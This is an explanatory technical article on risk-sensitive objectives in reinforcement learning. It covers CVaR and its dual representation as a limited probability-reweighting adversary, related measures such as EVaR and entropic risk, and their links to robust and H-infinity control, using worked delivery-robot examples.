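# Risk-sensitive and CVaR objectives in reinforcement learning: between expected and worst-case return

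## What lies between maximising the average and preparing for the worst?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Most methods train the agent to do well on average. Risk-sensitive methods give extra weight to bad results, so the agent will accept a somewhat lower average to avoid a disaster. The best-known risk-sensitive objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. A smaller fraction makes the agent more cautious.

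Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state once the agent acts in the current one. It also attaches a reward, which is just a number, to each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One run of a policy through the task is an episode, and the states and actions that happen to occur in it form a trajectory. The return is the total reward along the trajectory:

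Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Chance affects which states come next, so the same policy can earn a high return in one episode and a low one in another. Each policy therefore has a probability distribution of returns. These distributions have no natural order from worse to better, so training an agent requires an objective that reduces each one to a single number.

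### The mean and the worst case

The usual objective is the expected return, the average over all trajectories weighted by their probability. It is convenient because the expected return from a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected return from the next state, and most reinforcement learning algorithms use this recursion. It also guarantees that some optimal policy needs only the current state, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) recall in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. But a policy that maximises the average may take dangerous risks. In their example, a self-driving car might improve its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, mention surgical planning, where the shortest path to an organ may run too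 close to an artery. Averages make sense when an operation goes on long enough for the ups and downs to cancel, but Rockafellar (2007) points out in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* that nobody would accept a building that is safe only on average.

At the other extreme is the worst-case return, the lowest return a policy has a nonzero probability of producing. The agent looks for the policy whose worst-case return is highest. Some methods do this by training a second agent to make the first one fail. Rockafellar acknowledges that the approach has the advantage of requiring no probabilities, only a list of possible outcomes. The drawback is that only the worst outcome counts, even when it is extremely unlikely. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, observe that a car whose only goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.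 They accept worst-case analysis for some low-level control tasks, such as keeping a robot on a planned path.

In an invented example, a delivery robot can follow one of two policies. FAST takes a short cut and returns 100 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot gets stuck and the return is 0. SLOW takes a longer route and always returns 70. FAST has the higher mean, 90 against 70, but its worst case is 0 while SLOW's is 70. A one-in-ten chance of getting nothing is serious enough that either choice could be reasonable, depending on how much a failed delivery harms the owner beyond the missing reward. A scale between the two criteria would be useful for expressing that judgement.

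### Two weaker candidates

One familiar compromise is to take the mean and subtract some multiple of the variance. Variance measures spread in both directions, so a return far above the average lowers the score just as a return far below it does. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, four disturbances are equally likely, and two controllers respond to them at different costs. Subtracting each cost from 5 turns it into a return. The first controller then earns 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the four cases, and the second earns 3, 3, 2 and 1. The first does better in one case and equally well in the others. Yet its mean minus its variance is 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, while the second controller scores 2.25 − 0.6875 = 1.5625. An agent with this objective would choose the second controller, only because the first one's higher return in one case increases its variance. Using the standard deviation instead does not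 fix this in general. Rockafellar notes that such a rule can still rank an option below another that it matches or beats in every case.

Value-at-risk (VaR) looks only at the bad end. Fix a risk level α between 0 and 1. The VaR at level α is the α-quantile of the return, the threshold below which the worst fraction α of episodes lies. More exactly,

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α.

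For FAST, the VaR at α = 0.2 is 100, because only a tenth of episodes fail and the 0.2 quantile lies above their returns. If the robot also causes damage when it gets stuck, and the failure return drops from 0 to −1,000, the VaR at 0.2 is still 100. It marks where the bad tail begins and doesn't depend on how bad the returns inside the tail are. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme example with two controllers, where VaR at level 0.3 favours the one with a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion because its cost is a hundredth of a unit lower in another case.

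VaR also jumps as the risk level α changes. For FAST, it is 0 for every α up to 0.1 and 100 above that, so a tiny change in α can reverse the choice of policy.

Ignoring the far tail can be useful. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that data on extreme events are often poor, and that a measure that ignores the far tail also ignores the errors there. VaR estimates are therefore statistically more stable than CVaR estimates. But ignoring the size of a catastrophe is hard to justify for an agent meant to avoid catastrophes.

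### Averaging the worst fraction

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When returns vary continuously, this is the expected return given that the return is at or below VaR. CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. Finance papers mostly define CVaR for losses and give the level as 1 − α, so their 95% CVaR has α = 0.05.

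When only a few distinct returns are possible, the definition needs more care. FAST at α = 0.2 has a VaR of 100, and every episode returns 100 or less, so "the average given a return at or below VaR" would be the plain mean, 90. That is clearly not the average of the worst fifth. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) settled the matter in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* by splitting the lump of probability that sits at the threshold. The worst fifth of FAST consists of all the failures, which have probability 0.1, plus just enough successes to make up the other 0.1. Its average is

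(0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.2 = 50.

The same calculation gives a CVaR of 100 − 10/α for any α of at least 0.1. For smaller α, the worst fraction contains only failures, so the CVaR is 0. SLOW returns 70 in every episode, so its CVaR is 70 at every level.

| Risk level α | CVaR of FAST | CVaR of SLOW | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | FAST |
| 0.5 | 80 | 70 | FAST |
| 1/3 | 70 | 70 | equal |
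| 0.2 | 50 | 70 | SLOW |
| 0.1 | 0 | 70 | SLOW |

The preferred route changes at α = 1/3, where 100 − 10/α = 70. An owner who cares about the worst half of deliveries should send the robot by the short cut, but one who cares about the worst fifth should not. Between the table's entries, the CVaR of FAST changes continuously, without the jumps of VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR is in general continuous in the risk level, which is partly why α can be used to adjust risk aversion gradually.

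CVaR can never exceed VaR at the same level α, because CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of returns and VaR is the upper limit of that fraction. So if a policy's CVaR at level α is zero or more, its return falls below zero in at most a fraction α of episodes. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses this bound to connect CVaR with limits on the probability of a bad result.

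### The formula behind most algorithms

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the threshold first and then averaging below it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to do both at once. Restated for returns, their formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = max over w of [ w − E(w − Z)₊ / α ].

Here w is any number, which we can think of as a target, and (w − Z)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses the target, or zero if it reaches it. The bracket is the target minus 1/α times the average shortfall.

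Raising the target w by one small unit shows why the maximum is the CVaR. The first term grows by one unit. The shortfall also grows by one unit in every episode that misses the target, so the subtracted term grows by P(Z < w)/α. Raising w therefore increases the bracket as long as fewer than a fraction α of episodes miss, and stops increasing it at the α-quantile, which is VaR. With continuous returns, exactly a fraction α of episodes then fall short, by w − CVaR on average. The subtracted term is α(w − CVaR)/α = w − CVaR, so the bracket equals CVaR.

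For FAST at α = 0.2, the answer is again 50. When the target w is between 0 and 100, only the failures fall short of it, so the bracket is w − 0.1w/0.2 = w/2, which rises to 50 at w = 100. Above 100, the successes also fall short, and the bracket drops by 4 for each unit increase in w.

The formula also gives both extreme objectives. At α = 1 the bracket is w − E(w − Z)₊. A shortfall is never smaller than w − Z, so the bracket never exceeds the mean of Z, and it equals the mean once w is at least as high as every possible return. As α approaches 0, the weight 1/α on the expected shortfall grows without limit. Any fixed target above the worst possible return eventually gives a lower value than the worst return itself, so the best w and the CVaR both approach that return. CVaR thus covers the whole range from the mean to the worst case. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar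 and colleagues, 2015) showed that each point on the range is also an expected return against an adversary of limited strength.

The bracket contains only an ordinary expectation, which a program can estimate by averaging over sampled episodes. The program can then search for the best target and policy together, without computing VaR for each policy.

### What over-conservatism means

If the short cut is made much safer, so that the robot gets stuck only once in a million trips, FAST still returns either 100 or 0. Its worst-case return is still 0 and SLOW's is 70, so a worst-case agent still goes the long way round. It gives up 30 on practically every trip to avoid losing 70 about once in a million trips.

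The CVaR of FAST at α = 0.01 is now

100 × (1 − 0.000001/0.01) = 99.99.

Even among the worst hundredth of trips, only one in ten thousand is a failure. CVaR would prefer SLOW only at risk levels below about 0.0000033. Worst-case objectives are over-conservative in the sense that, unlike CVaR, they consider which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are. An event too rare to matter therefore influences the agent's choice as much as one that happens one time in ten.

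CVaR can still reflect rare events if they are severe enough. If the one-in-a-million failure had a return of −1,000,000,000 instead of 0, the CVaR of FAST at α = 0.01 would fall from 99.99 to about −99,900, far below that of SLOW. SLOW would also have the higher mean. The VaR of FAST at 0.01 would stay at 100.

Over-conservatism takes a slightly different form when an agent plans with simulations, because the worst case is then only the worst one that happened to turn up. A thousand simulated trips by the safer short cut will almost certainly contain no failure, and the worst-case score will favour FAST. A million trips will contain at least one failure with a probability of about 63%, and the score will then favour SLOW. The choice therefore depends on luck and on how many simulations the agent runs. *RCSP* (2026), on planning for robots that move through changing surroundings, rejects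 the single worst simulation partly for this brittleness. Its case is a design argument, but the arithmetic of FAST and SLOW supports it. A robot that plans for the worst simulation may brake, hesitate, make long detours or never finish its route, even when most of the simulated futures are safe. Scoring by the mean has the opposite fault, because rare dangers barely affect the average. The *RCSP* planner instead averages the riskiest fraction α of its simulations.

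CVaR can still be over-conservative if α is too small for the problem. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that when the worst outcome has a probability greater than α, CVaR equals that outcome. In the original example, failures happen one time in ten, so an agent trained at α = 0.05 is effectively a worst-case agent and would still choose SLOW even if successful trips by the short cut returned a million.

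CVaR also requires probabilities for outcomes in the tail, where data are scarcest, whereas the worst case requires no probabilities. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can perform worse than VaR when the model of the tail is wrong. If the robot's designers believed that the short cut failed once in a million trips when it really failed once in ten trips, they would calculate a CVaR of 99.99 at α = 0.01, but the true value would be 0.

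## Why is CVaR the same as defending against a limited adversary?

The designers were wrong to think the short cut failed once in a million trips. CVaR gives some protection against errors like this because the CVaR at level α is exactly the lowest expected return that a limited adversary can cause by changing the probabilities. The adversary cannot make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before.

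At α = 0.01, the adversary can multiply the failure rate of the safer short cut by at most 100, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. This lowers the mean return to 99.99, the CVaR calculated earlier. But the true failure rate was one in ten, 100,000 times what the designers believed. The adversary could have reached that rate only if α were 0.00001 or smaller. At α = 0.00001, the CVaR is 90, which is the true mean.

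### Reweighting the outcomes

The adversary gives every outcome a weight ξ, which multiplies its probability. A weight of 2 doubles the probability and a weight of 0 removes the outcome. No weight may be negative or exceed 1/α. The weights must also average 1 under the original probabilities, since otherwise the new probabilities would not add up to 1. The claim is then

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

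This is the dual representation of CVaR, and the set of permitted weightings is its risk envelope. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) also describes the envelope as a cap of 1/α on the factor by which any outcome's probability can grow. Rockafellar treats each weighting as an alternative probability distribution, which a decision maker might consider because they don't fully trust the original.

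The adversary can lower the mean by moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one whose weight is still below the cap of 1/α. It can keep doing this until the worst outcomes all have weight 1/α and the best ones have weight 0. The outcomes with full weight then make up the worst fraction α of the original distribution, and multiplying their probabilities by 1/α makes them add up to 1. The new mean is therefore the average over the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR. If an outcome at the threshold has too much probability to fit entirely within that fraction, it gets a weight between 0 and 1/α, which has the same effect as including only part of its probability. Pflug and Pichler, in *Multistage Optimization*, describe the optimal weights as running opposite to the outcomes, with higher weights on lower returns.

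The target formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev leads to the same result. For any target w and any permitted weights,

E[ξZ] = w − E[ξ(w − Z)] ≥ w − E[ξ(w − Z)₊] ≥ w − E(w − Z)₊/α.

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The first inequality replaces w − Z with the shortfall, which is never smaller, and the second raises every weight to its cap. The last expression is the bracket from the target formula. Its maximum over all targets is the CVaR, so no permitted weighting can push the mean below the CVaR. Both inequalities become equalities when w is the VaR and the adversary gives outcomes below it the maximum weight and outcomes above it zero weight, so the adversary can lower the mean to exactly the CVaR.

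In the original delivery example, α = 1/3 gives the adversary a budget of 3. It raises FAST's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and the probability of success has to fall from 0.9 to 0.7. The mean becomes

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70,

the same as SLOW's. SLOW has only one outcome, whose weight has to be 1, so its mean stays at 70 whatever the budget. The break-even point at α = 1/3 thus has a practical meaning: the short cut is better on average as long as failures are less than three times as common as the model predicts. With a budget of 5 the adversary makes half of all trips fail, and the mean is 50. With a budget of 10 it makes failure certain. Any budget beyond that is useless against FAST, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

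### From outcomes to transitions

In an MDP, a return results from a long chain of transitions, but errors in a model are usually about single transitions, such as how often a wheel slips on wet ground. Chow and colleagues extended the equivalence to an adversary who interferes with individual transitions.

They consider a fixed policy and episodes of T steps. The model gives a probability P_t(x_t | x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) for reaching state x_t at step t, after action a_{t−1} in state x_{t−1}. The adversary multiplies each such probability by a number δ_t(x_t | x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which cannot be negative. The new probabilities of the possible next states must still add up to 1. The adversary also has a perturbation budget η, at least 1, which limits the product of its multipliers along every trajectory:

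δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η.

Their Proposition 1, restated for returns, is

CVaR_{1/η}(Z) = min over permitted δ of E_δ[Z],

where E_δ is the expectation under the altered transitions. With η = 1 the adversary can change nothing, and the CVaR is the ordinary mean.

The proposition guarantees that if the real transition probabilities differ from the model's by factors whose product never exceeds η on any trajectory, the policy's real expected return is at least the CVaR calculated from the model. This guarantee covers only the expected return, and the real CVaR may be lower than the calculated one because real returns still vary by chance.

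One half of the proof shows that the adversary cannot push the mean below the CVaR. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the altered probability is the original one times the product of the multipliers. As a weight on the whole trajectory, this product is never negative, is at most η, and averages 1 because the altered probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1. These are the conditions on ξ in the dual representation, with 1/α = η.

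The other half shows that the adversary can actually reach the CVaR. It starts from the optimal weights ξ on whole trajectories and has to turn them into a multiplier for each step. Call the states and actions so far the history h. Let W(h) be the average of ξ over all the ways the episode could continue from h, under the original probabilities. At the start of the episode W is 1, and at the end it is the trajectory's own weight ξ. For each transition the adversary uses the multiplier

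δ = W(history after the transition) / W(history before it).

The value of W before a transition is the average of its possible values afterwards, so the altered probabilities add up to 1. In the product of the multipliers along a trajectory, the intermediate values of W cancel, leaving ξ, which is at most η. If W(h) is 0, the adversary never lets the episode reach h, so any multipliers can be used from there on. Pflug and Pichler use the same kind of ratio to split CVaR between the stages of a decision.

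These multipliers depend on the whole history, so the adversary must remember it. Chow and colleagues write δ_t as a function of only the time step, current state, action and next state, so their equality, taken literally, can fail. In their proof, they convert trajectory weights back to such multipliers without discussing the dependence on earlier history.

Suppose a robot makes two trips, returning to the depot in between. Each trip fails half the time, and the return is the number of successful trips. At η = 4/3, and so α = 3/4, the worst three quarters of episodes are those with at least one failure, and their average return is 2/3. An adversary that remembers the first trip can produce the same mean. It raises the probability that the first trip fails to 2/3, then leaves the second trip alone if the first failed and makes it fail if the first succeeded. An adversary that sees only that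 the robot is back at the depot must treat the second trip the same way in both cases, so the lowest mean it can reach is 5/6.

Letting the adversary see the history fixes the problem, as does including in the state whatever matters about the past. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes the history in the state when it extends the proposition to agents that are unsure which environment they are in. Its proof again shows that the weights on trajectories are bounded and average 1.

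The equality also needs a deterministic policy. Suppose the environment is deterministic, but the agent tosses a coin to choose between a route that returns 100 and one that returns 0. The CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, but an adversary who can alter only the environment's transitions has nothing to alter, so the mean return stays at 50. Godbout and Durand note that work on this form of CVaR usually assumes deterministic policies, to separate the environment's randomness from the policy's.

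### How the adversary spends its budget

Because the multipliers along a trajectory are multiplied together, a budget of 8 allows three doublings or one eightfold increase. Chow and colleagues stress that an adversary with a small budget cannot make the worst happen at every step. It is therefore much weaker than an adversary whose budget is renewed at each step. Osogami had earlier connected this stronger adversary with risk measured step by step.

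If the adversary multiplies a transition's probability by δ, its budget after that transition changes from η to η/δ. For example, doubling the probability of a bad transition leaves the adversary half its budget for the rest of that trajectory. Making a transition less likely increases the budget that remains after it. The risk level correspondingly changes from α to αδ.

Pflug and Pichler work through an example from Artzner and colleagues. The first step leads to one of two branches with equal probability, and each branch ends in one of three equally likely returns. The returns are −10, 12 and 14 on branch A, and −20, 22 and 22 on branch B. At α = 2/3 the CVaR is the average of the worst four of the six returns, which is −1.

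The adversary's budget is 3/2. It raises the probability of branch A from 1/2 to 3/4, although the worst return of all is on branch B. This uses up the whole budget on A, so the adversary has to accept that branch's ordinary mean of 5⅓. The probability of B falls to 1/4, a multiplier of 1/2, which leaves a budget of 3 there. That is enough to make the return of −20 certain and get rid of both 22s. The overall mean is

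3/4 × 5⅓ + 1/4 × (−20) = −1.

If the adversary instead got a fresh budget of 3/2 after reaching a branch, the lowest mean it could force on either branch would be 1. The CVaR of the whole episode is below 1 because the adversary can divide its budget unevenly between the branches.

The limit on the product matters most when several misfortunes can happen in one episode. Suppose instead that a robot has a 0.001 probability of crashing at each of 100 steps, any crash ends the episode, and all crashes are equally bad. The overall probability of a crash is about 9.5%. Because the robot can crash only once, the adversary never has to save budget for a second crash. With η = 5, it can raise the overall probability to about 48%. It multiplies the crash probability by 5 at the first step and by about 8.6 at the last. The multiplier grows because the adversary makes each safe step less likely, which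 adds to its budget when that step occurs.

An adversary with the same budget has less influence over small setbacks that can happen at every step. On a trajectory with 100 setbacks in a row, it can make each one only about 1.6% more likely if it treats all the steps alike. CVaR therefore protects an agent much more against a wrong estimate of a single fatal event's probability than against a small error that repeats throughout the episode.

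Several algorithms track the running budget. Chow and colleagues' planning method adds the current risk level to the state, but Godbout and Durand report that it can return a suboptimal policy. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) formulates the same problem as a game between agent and adversary, and *ACReL* (2021) trains the adversary as a separate policy.

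### What the adversary cannot do

As Godbout and Durand point out, an adversary who multiplies probabilities can affect only events that already have some chance of happening, because zero times any number is still zero. If the designers leave an event out of the model, CVaR does not account for it at any risk level.

The extreme case is a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, where only one trajectory is possible and its weight must be 1. The CVaR then equals the mean at every α and protects against nothing. Suppose SLOW's longer route crosses an old bridge that always holds in the designers' model. SLOW's CVaR is still 70 at α = 0.000001, so an agent trained at that level would take the bridge as readily as one trained for the average. If the bridge instead had a 0.001 probability of collapsing in the model, a budget of 10 would cover a true probability of up to 0.01, and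 a budget of 100 would cover up to 0.1. Designers who worry about an event must give it some probability in the model before a lower α can make the agent cautious about it. A CVaR agent trained in a simulator with hardly any randomness therefore has little reason for caution.

The adversary is also limited to changing how often things happen. It cannot push the robot sideways, falsify a sensor reading or lower the reward for reaching a state. If the model includes gusts of wind as chance events, the adversary can make strong gusts more frequent, but it cannot create one stronger than any in the model.

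Chow and colleagues tested a kind of error outside these limits. A simulated vehicle had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and at each step it had a 5% chance of moving to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle ended the mission with a large penalty. The researchers used the same map to compute one policy for the mean and another for the CVaR at α = 0.11, a budget of about 9. They then made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of shifting by one cell, and ran each policy 20 times on each map. The policy computed for the mean failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average return was slightly lower, at −18.9 compared with −18.1.

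Proposition 1 does not by itself explain this result. When an obstacle moves, entering a cell that was safe in the model can end the mission, and no reweighting of the original trajectories can produce a collision there. The likely explanation is that the wider margin the CVaR policy kept around obstacles because of the random moves also helped when the obstacles shifted by one cell. A new obstacle in open ground, where the random moves gave the vehicle no reason to keep a margin, could have stopped either policy.

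## Which adversaries correspond to other measures of risk?

CVaR limits its adversary by capping how much likelier any outcome can become. Other limits give other measures of risk, and for a large family of measures the match is exact. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, listed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Restated for returns, a measure ρ is coherent if:

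- a return that is at least as high in every outcome never scores lower;
- adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score;
- multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number;
- two returns added together score at least as much as they do separately, so ρ(Y + Z) ≥ ρ(Y) + ρ(Z).

The representation theorem says that the coherent measures are exactly the worst-case expectations. With finitely many outcomes, as Agrawal, Doko and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time*, state it, every coherent measure has the form

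ρ(Z) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[Z]

for some closed, convex set 𝒬 of probability distributions. Choosing a coherent measure therefore means choosing which distributions an adversary may use. If 𝒬 contains only the model's own distribution, the measure is the mean. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the measure is the worst case.

A worst-case expectation has all four properties. The first three hold for every expectation, so they hold for the lowest one. The fourth holds because the adversary must use one distribution for both parts of a sum, but can use a different one for each part when they are scored separately. Conversely, any ρ with the four properties is a worst-case expectation. The last two properties make ρ a concave function that scales with its input, and any such function is the minimum of the linear functions that lie on or above it. Each linear function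 is a weighted sum of the return over outcomes. The first property rules out negative weights and the second makes them add up to 1, so the weights are probabilities.

VaR has no such adversary because it violates the fourth property. Suppose two robots take the original short cut independently, and each gets stuck 10% of the time. At α = 0.15, the VaR of each robot's return is 100. At least one robot gets stuck 19% of the time, so the VaR of their combined return is also 100, but the fourth property requires it to be at least 200. Subtracting the variance from the mean violates the first property, as the example of the two controllers showed.

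Many coherent risk measures can be built from CVaR. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, recalls Kusuoka's theorem that any coherent measure depending only on the distribution of returns is the lowest value among some set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different risk levels.

### An adversary who pays

Instead of forbidding some distributions, we can allow all of them and charge the adversary for departing from the model. The usual charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution Q from the model's distribution P:

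KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)].

The ratio Q/P is the weight ξ from the dual representation of CVaR, so the KL divergence is the average of log ξ under Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and infinite when Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P.

This adversary corresponds to the entropic objective,

Ent_β(Z) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)], with β > 0.

The exponential grows quickly as the return falls, so bad outcomes dominate the average, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of return. The equivalence is

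Ent_β(Z) = min over Q of { E_Q[Z] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }.

The adversary minimizes the agent's score, which is the mean return plus 1/β for each unit of divergence.

To prove this, write M for E[exp(−βZ)] and let Q* be the distribution P exp(−βZ)/M, which raises the probabilities of low returns and reduces those of high ones. Since log(Q*/P) = −βZ − log M, any other distribution Q satisfies

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − β E_Q[Z] − log M.

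Dividing by β and rearranging gives

E_Q[Z] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/β) log M + (1/β) KL(Q‖Q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, known as the exponential tilt of P, and the minimum is the entropic objective.

For the original FAST policy, which fails one time in ten, β = 0.025 gives an entropic value of 70, the same as SLOW's. The adversary raises the failure rate to about 57.5%, which lowers the mean to 42.5, and the penalty for this change adds back 27.5.

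When β is small, the penalty on divergence is large, and the entropic value is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, the penalty shrinks and the value approaches the worst case. FAST's value is 89.5 at β = 0.001, 84 at 0.01, 23 at 0.1 and 2.3 at 1.

Unlike α, β depends on the units of reward. If every return were ten times as large, the adversary could do ten times the damage for the same penalty, so the agent would become more cautious at the same β. A designer who rescales the rewards therefore has to rescale β too. Because of this dependence on scale, the entropic objective lacks the third property and is not coherent.

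The payment does lead to a useful guarantee. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, point out that the duality bounds performance under a true model that differs from the designers' one. For returns, the bound is

true expected return ≥ Ent_β(Z) − (1/β) KL(true‖model).

If FAST really failed half the time, the bound at β = 0.025 would be 49.5, just below the true mean of 50. The entropic guarantee covers any model with a finite divergence, though it weakens as the divergence grows, whereas CVaR's guarantee covers only models within its budget.

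### Entropic value-at-risk

Replacing the payment with a fixed cap makes the measure coherent. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced, is the lowest mean the adversary can reach when the KL divergence may not exceed log(1/α):

EVaR_α(Z) = min { E_Q[Z] : KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/α) }.

It can also be calculated from the entropic objective:

EVaR_α(Z) = max over β > 0 of [ Ent_β(Z) − (1/β) log(1/α) ].

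By the duality, the bracketed expression is a lower bound, for any β, on the mean of every distribution within the cap. EVaR uses the β that gives the tightest bound, so users set α and the calculation determines β.

EVaR never exceeds CVaR at the same α. CVaR's adversary may not use weights above 1/α, so the average logarithm of its weights is at most log(1/α), which is the limit on EVaR's adversary. EVaR's adversary can therefore use every distribution available to CVaR's adversary, plus others with a few weights above 1/α.

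At α = 1/3, CVaR's adversary triples FAST's failure rate, which gives a CVaR of 70. This change has a KL divergence of only 0.15, while EVaR's adversary is allowed a divergence of up to log 3, about 1.10. It can therefore raise the failure rate to 0.72, which gives an EVaR of about 28. EVaR is thus more cautious than CVaR at the same α. An agent maximizing CVaR chooses SLOW when α is below 1/3, while one maximizing EVaR chooses it when α is below about 0.86.

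The gap is wider for rare events. In the safer version of the short cut, the robot gets stuck once in a million trips. At α = 1/3, CVaR's adversary can raise that to three in a million, which gives a CVaR of 99.9997. EVaR's adversary can raise it to slightly over one in ten, which gives an EVaR of about 90. Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge weight adds little to the divergence until the new probability is substantial. EVaR at α = 1/3 would therefore have allowed for the designers' mistake about the failure rate, while CVaR needed α = 0.00001 to do so.

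EVaR also takes account of good outcomes, because its exponential tilt gives every possible outcome some weight. CVaR ignores improvements to returns above its threshold. As long as the worst return has probability less than α, improving any possible outcome raises the EVaR. *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) cites this property, strong monotonicity, as an advantage over CVaR.

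EVaR, like CVaR, does not account for events that have zero probability under the model. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this EVaR's blind spot and develops a counterpart based on the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability moves between outcomes, so it can remain finite when an outcome had zero probability under the model.

### Choosing what counts as fragile

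Agrawal and colleagues also describe an adversary who can move a limited amount of probability between possible outcomes. At level α the limit is √(½ log(1/α)), capped at 1. They call the resulting measure total value-at-risk (TVaR) and prove that VaR ≥ CVaR ≥ EVaR ≥ TVaR at every α.

At α = 1/3, this adversary can move 0.74 of the probability. The TVaR is about 16 for the original short cut and still only 26 for the far safer one. It hardly matters how rare a failure originally was, so TVaR is almost as over-conservative here as the worst case.

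*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) explains such differences by studying adversaries with very small budgets. If the budget limits KL divergence, the drop in the mean is proportional to the standard deviation of the return. If it limits the amount of probability moved, the drop is proportional to the gap between the best and worst returns. The original short cut has a standard deviation of 30 and the safer one 0.1, but the gap is 100 for both. The paper recommends choosing the adversary according to the kind of sensitivity the designer wants to reduce. This seems better than following convention, since the examples above differ so much at the same α.

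### From exponential costs to robust control

The entropic objective is much older than CVaR. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) maximised the certain equivalent of the reward in an MDP, which is the guaranteed amount the agent would accept in place of the uncertain reward. They assumed that adding a fixed amount to every return would not change the agent's attitude to risk, and this assumption leads to the exponential formula.

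Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, applied an exponential objective to linear-quadratic control. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus normally distributed noise, and costs are quadratic. The ordinary solution, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), uses the same control rule however large the noise is. Jacobson's controller is also linear, but its rule depends on the size of the noise. Jacobson showed that, when the controller is risk-averse, it also solves a game without randomness in which an opponent chooses the disturbances.

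In this setting β has an upper limit. Suppose a disturbance w has mean 0 and variance σ², and the return is −kw²/2. An adversary who shifts the mean of w by h lowers the expected return by kh²/2 but incurs a penalty of h²/(2βσ²), which is added to the return. If βkσ² is greater than 1, the reduction grows faster than the penalty, and the adversary can make the total arbitrarily low. A controller can reduce k by correcting errors more forcefully, but only up to a point. Above some critical β, the adversary can drive the total to minus infinity whichever controller is used. Peter Whittle, who developed the theory after Jacobson, called this "neurotic breakdown".

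Below the critical value, raising β reduces the spread of returns but lowers their average. In an example from Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, raising β from 0 to 1.25 lowers the mean return from −0.320 to −0.335 and the standard deviation from 0.387 to 0.354. Raising β to 2 lowers the mean much further, to −0.386, but reduces the standard deviation only to 0.348.

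Breakdown cannot happen when returns are bounded, as in the delivery example. It also cannot happen with EVaR as long as some β gives a finite value, because EVaR takes the maximum over β, and any β that gives minus infinity does not affect that maximum.

Meanwhile, engineers were developing H-infinity control, which assigns no probabilities to disturbances and limits how much the system can amplify their energy. *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers* (Glover and Doyle, 1988) connected the two approaches. Many controllers can satisfy a given limit, and the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the long-run risk-sensitive controller. In Dupuis and colleagues' formulation, for a fixed noise level, β is inversely proportional to the square of the amplification limit. Near β = 0, the limit is so loose that the controller is the ordinary LQR. Raising β tightens the limit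 until, at the breakdown point, no controller can meet a stricter one.

Dupuis and colleagues note that in continuous time, the KL divergence between two models with different noise intensities is infinite. The guarantee therefore protects the controller against a steady force that the designers left out, but not against noise that they underestimated.

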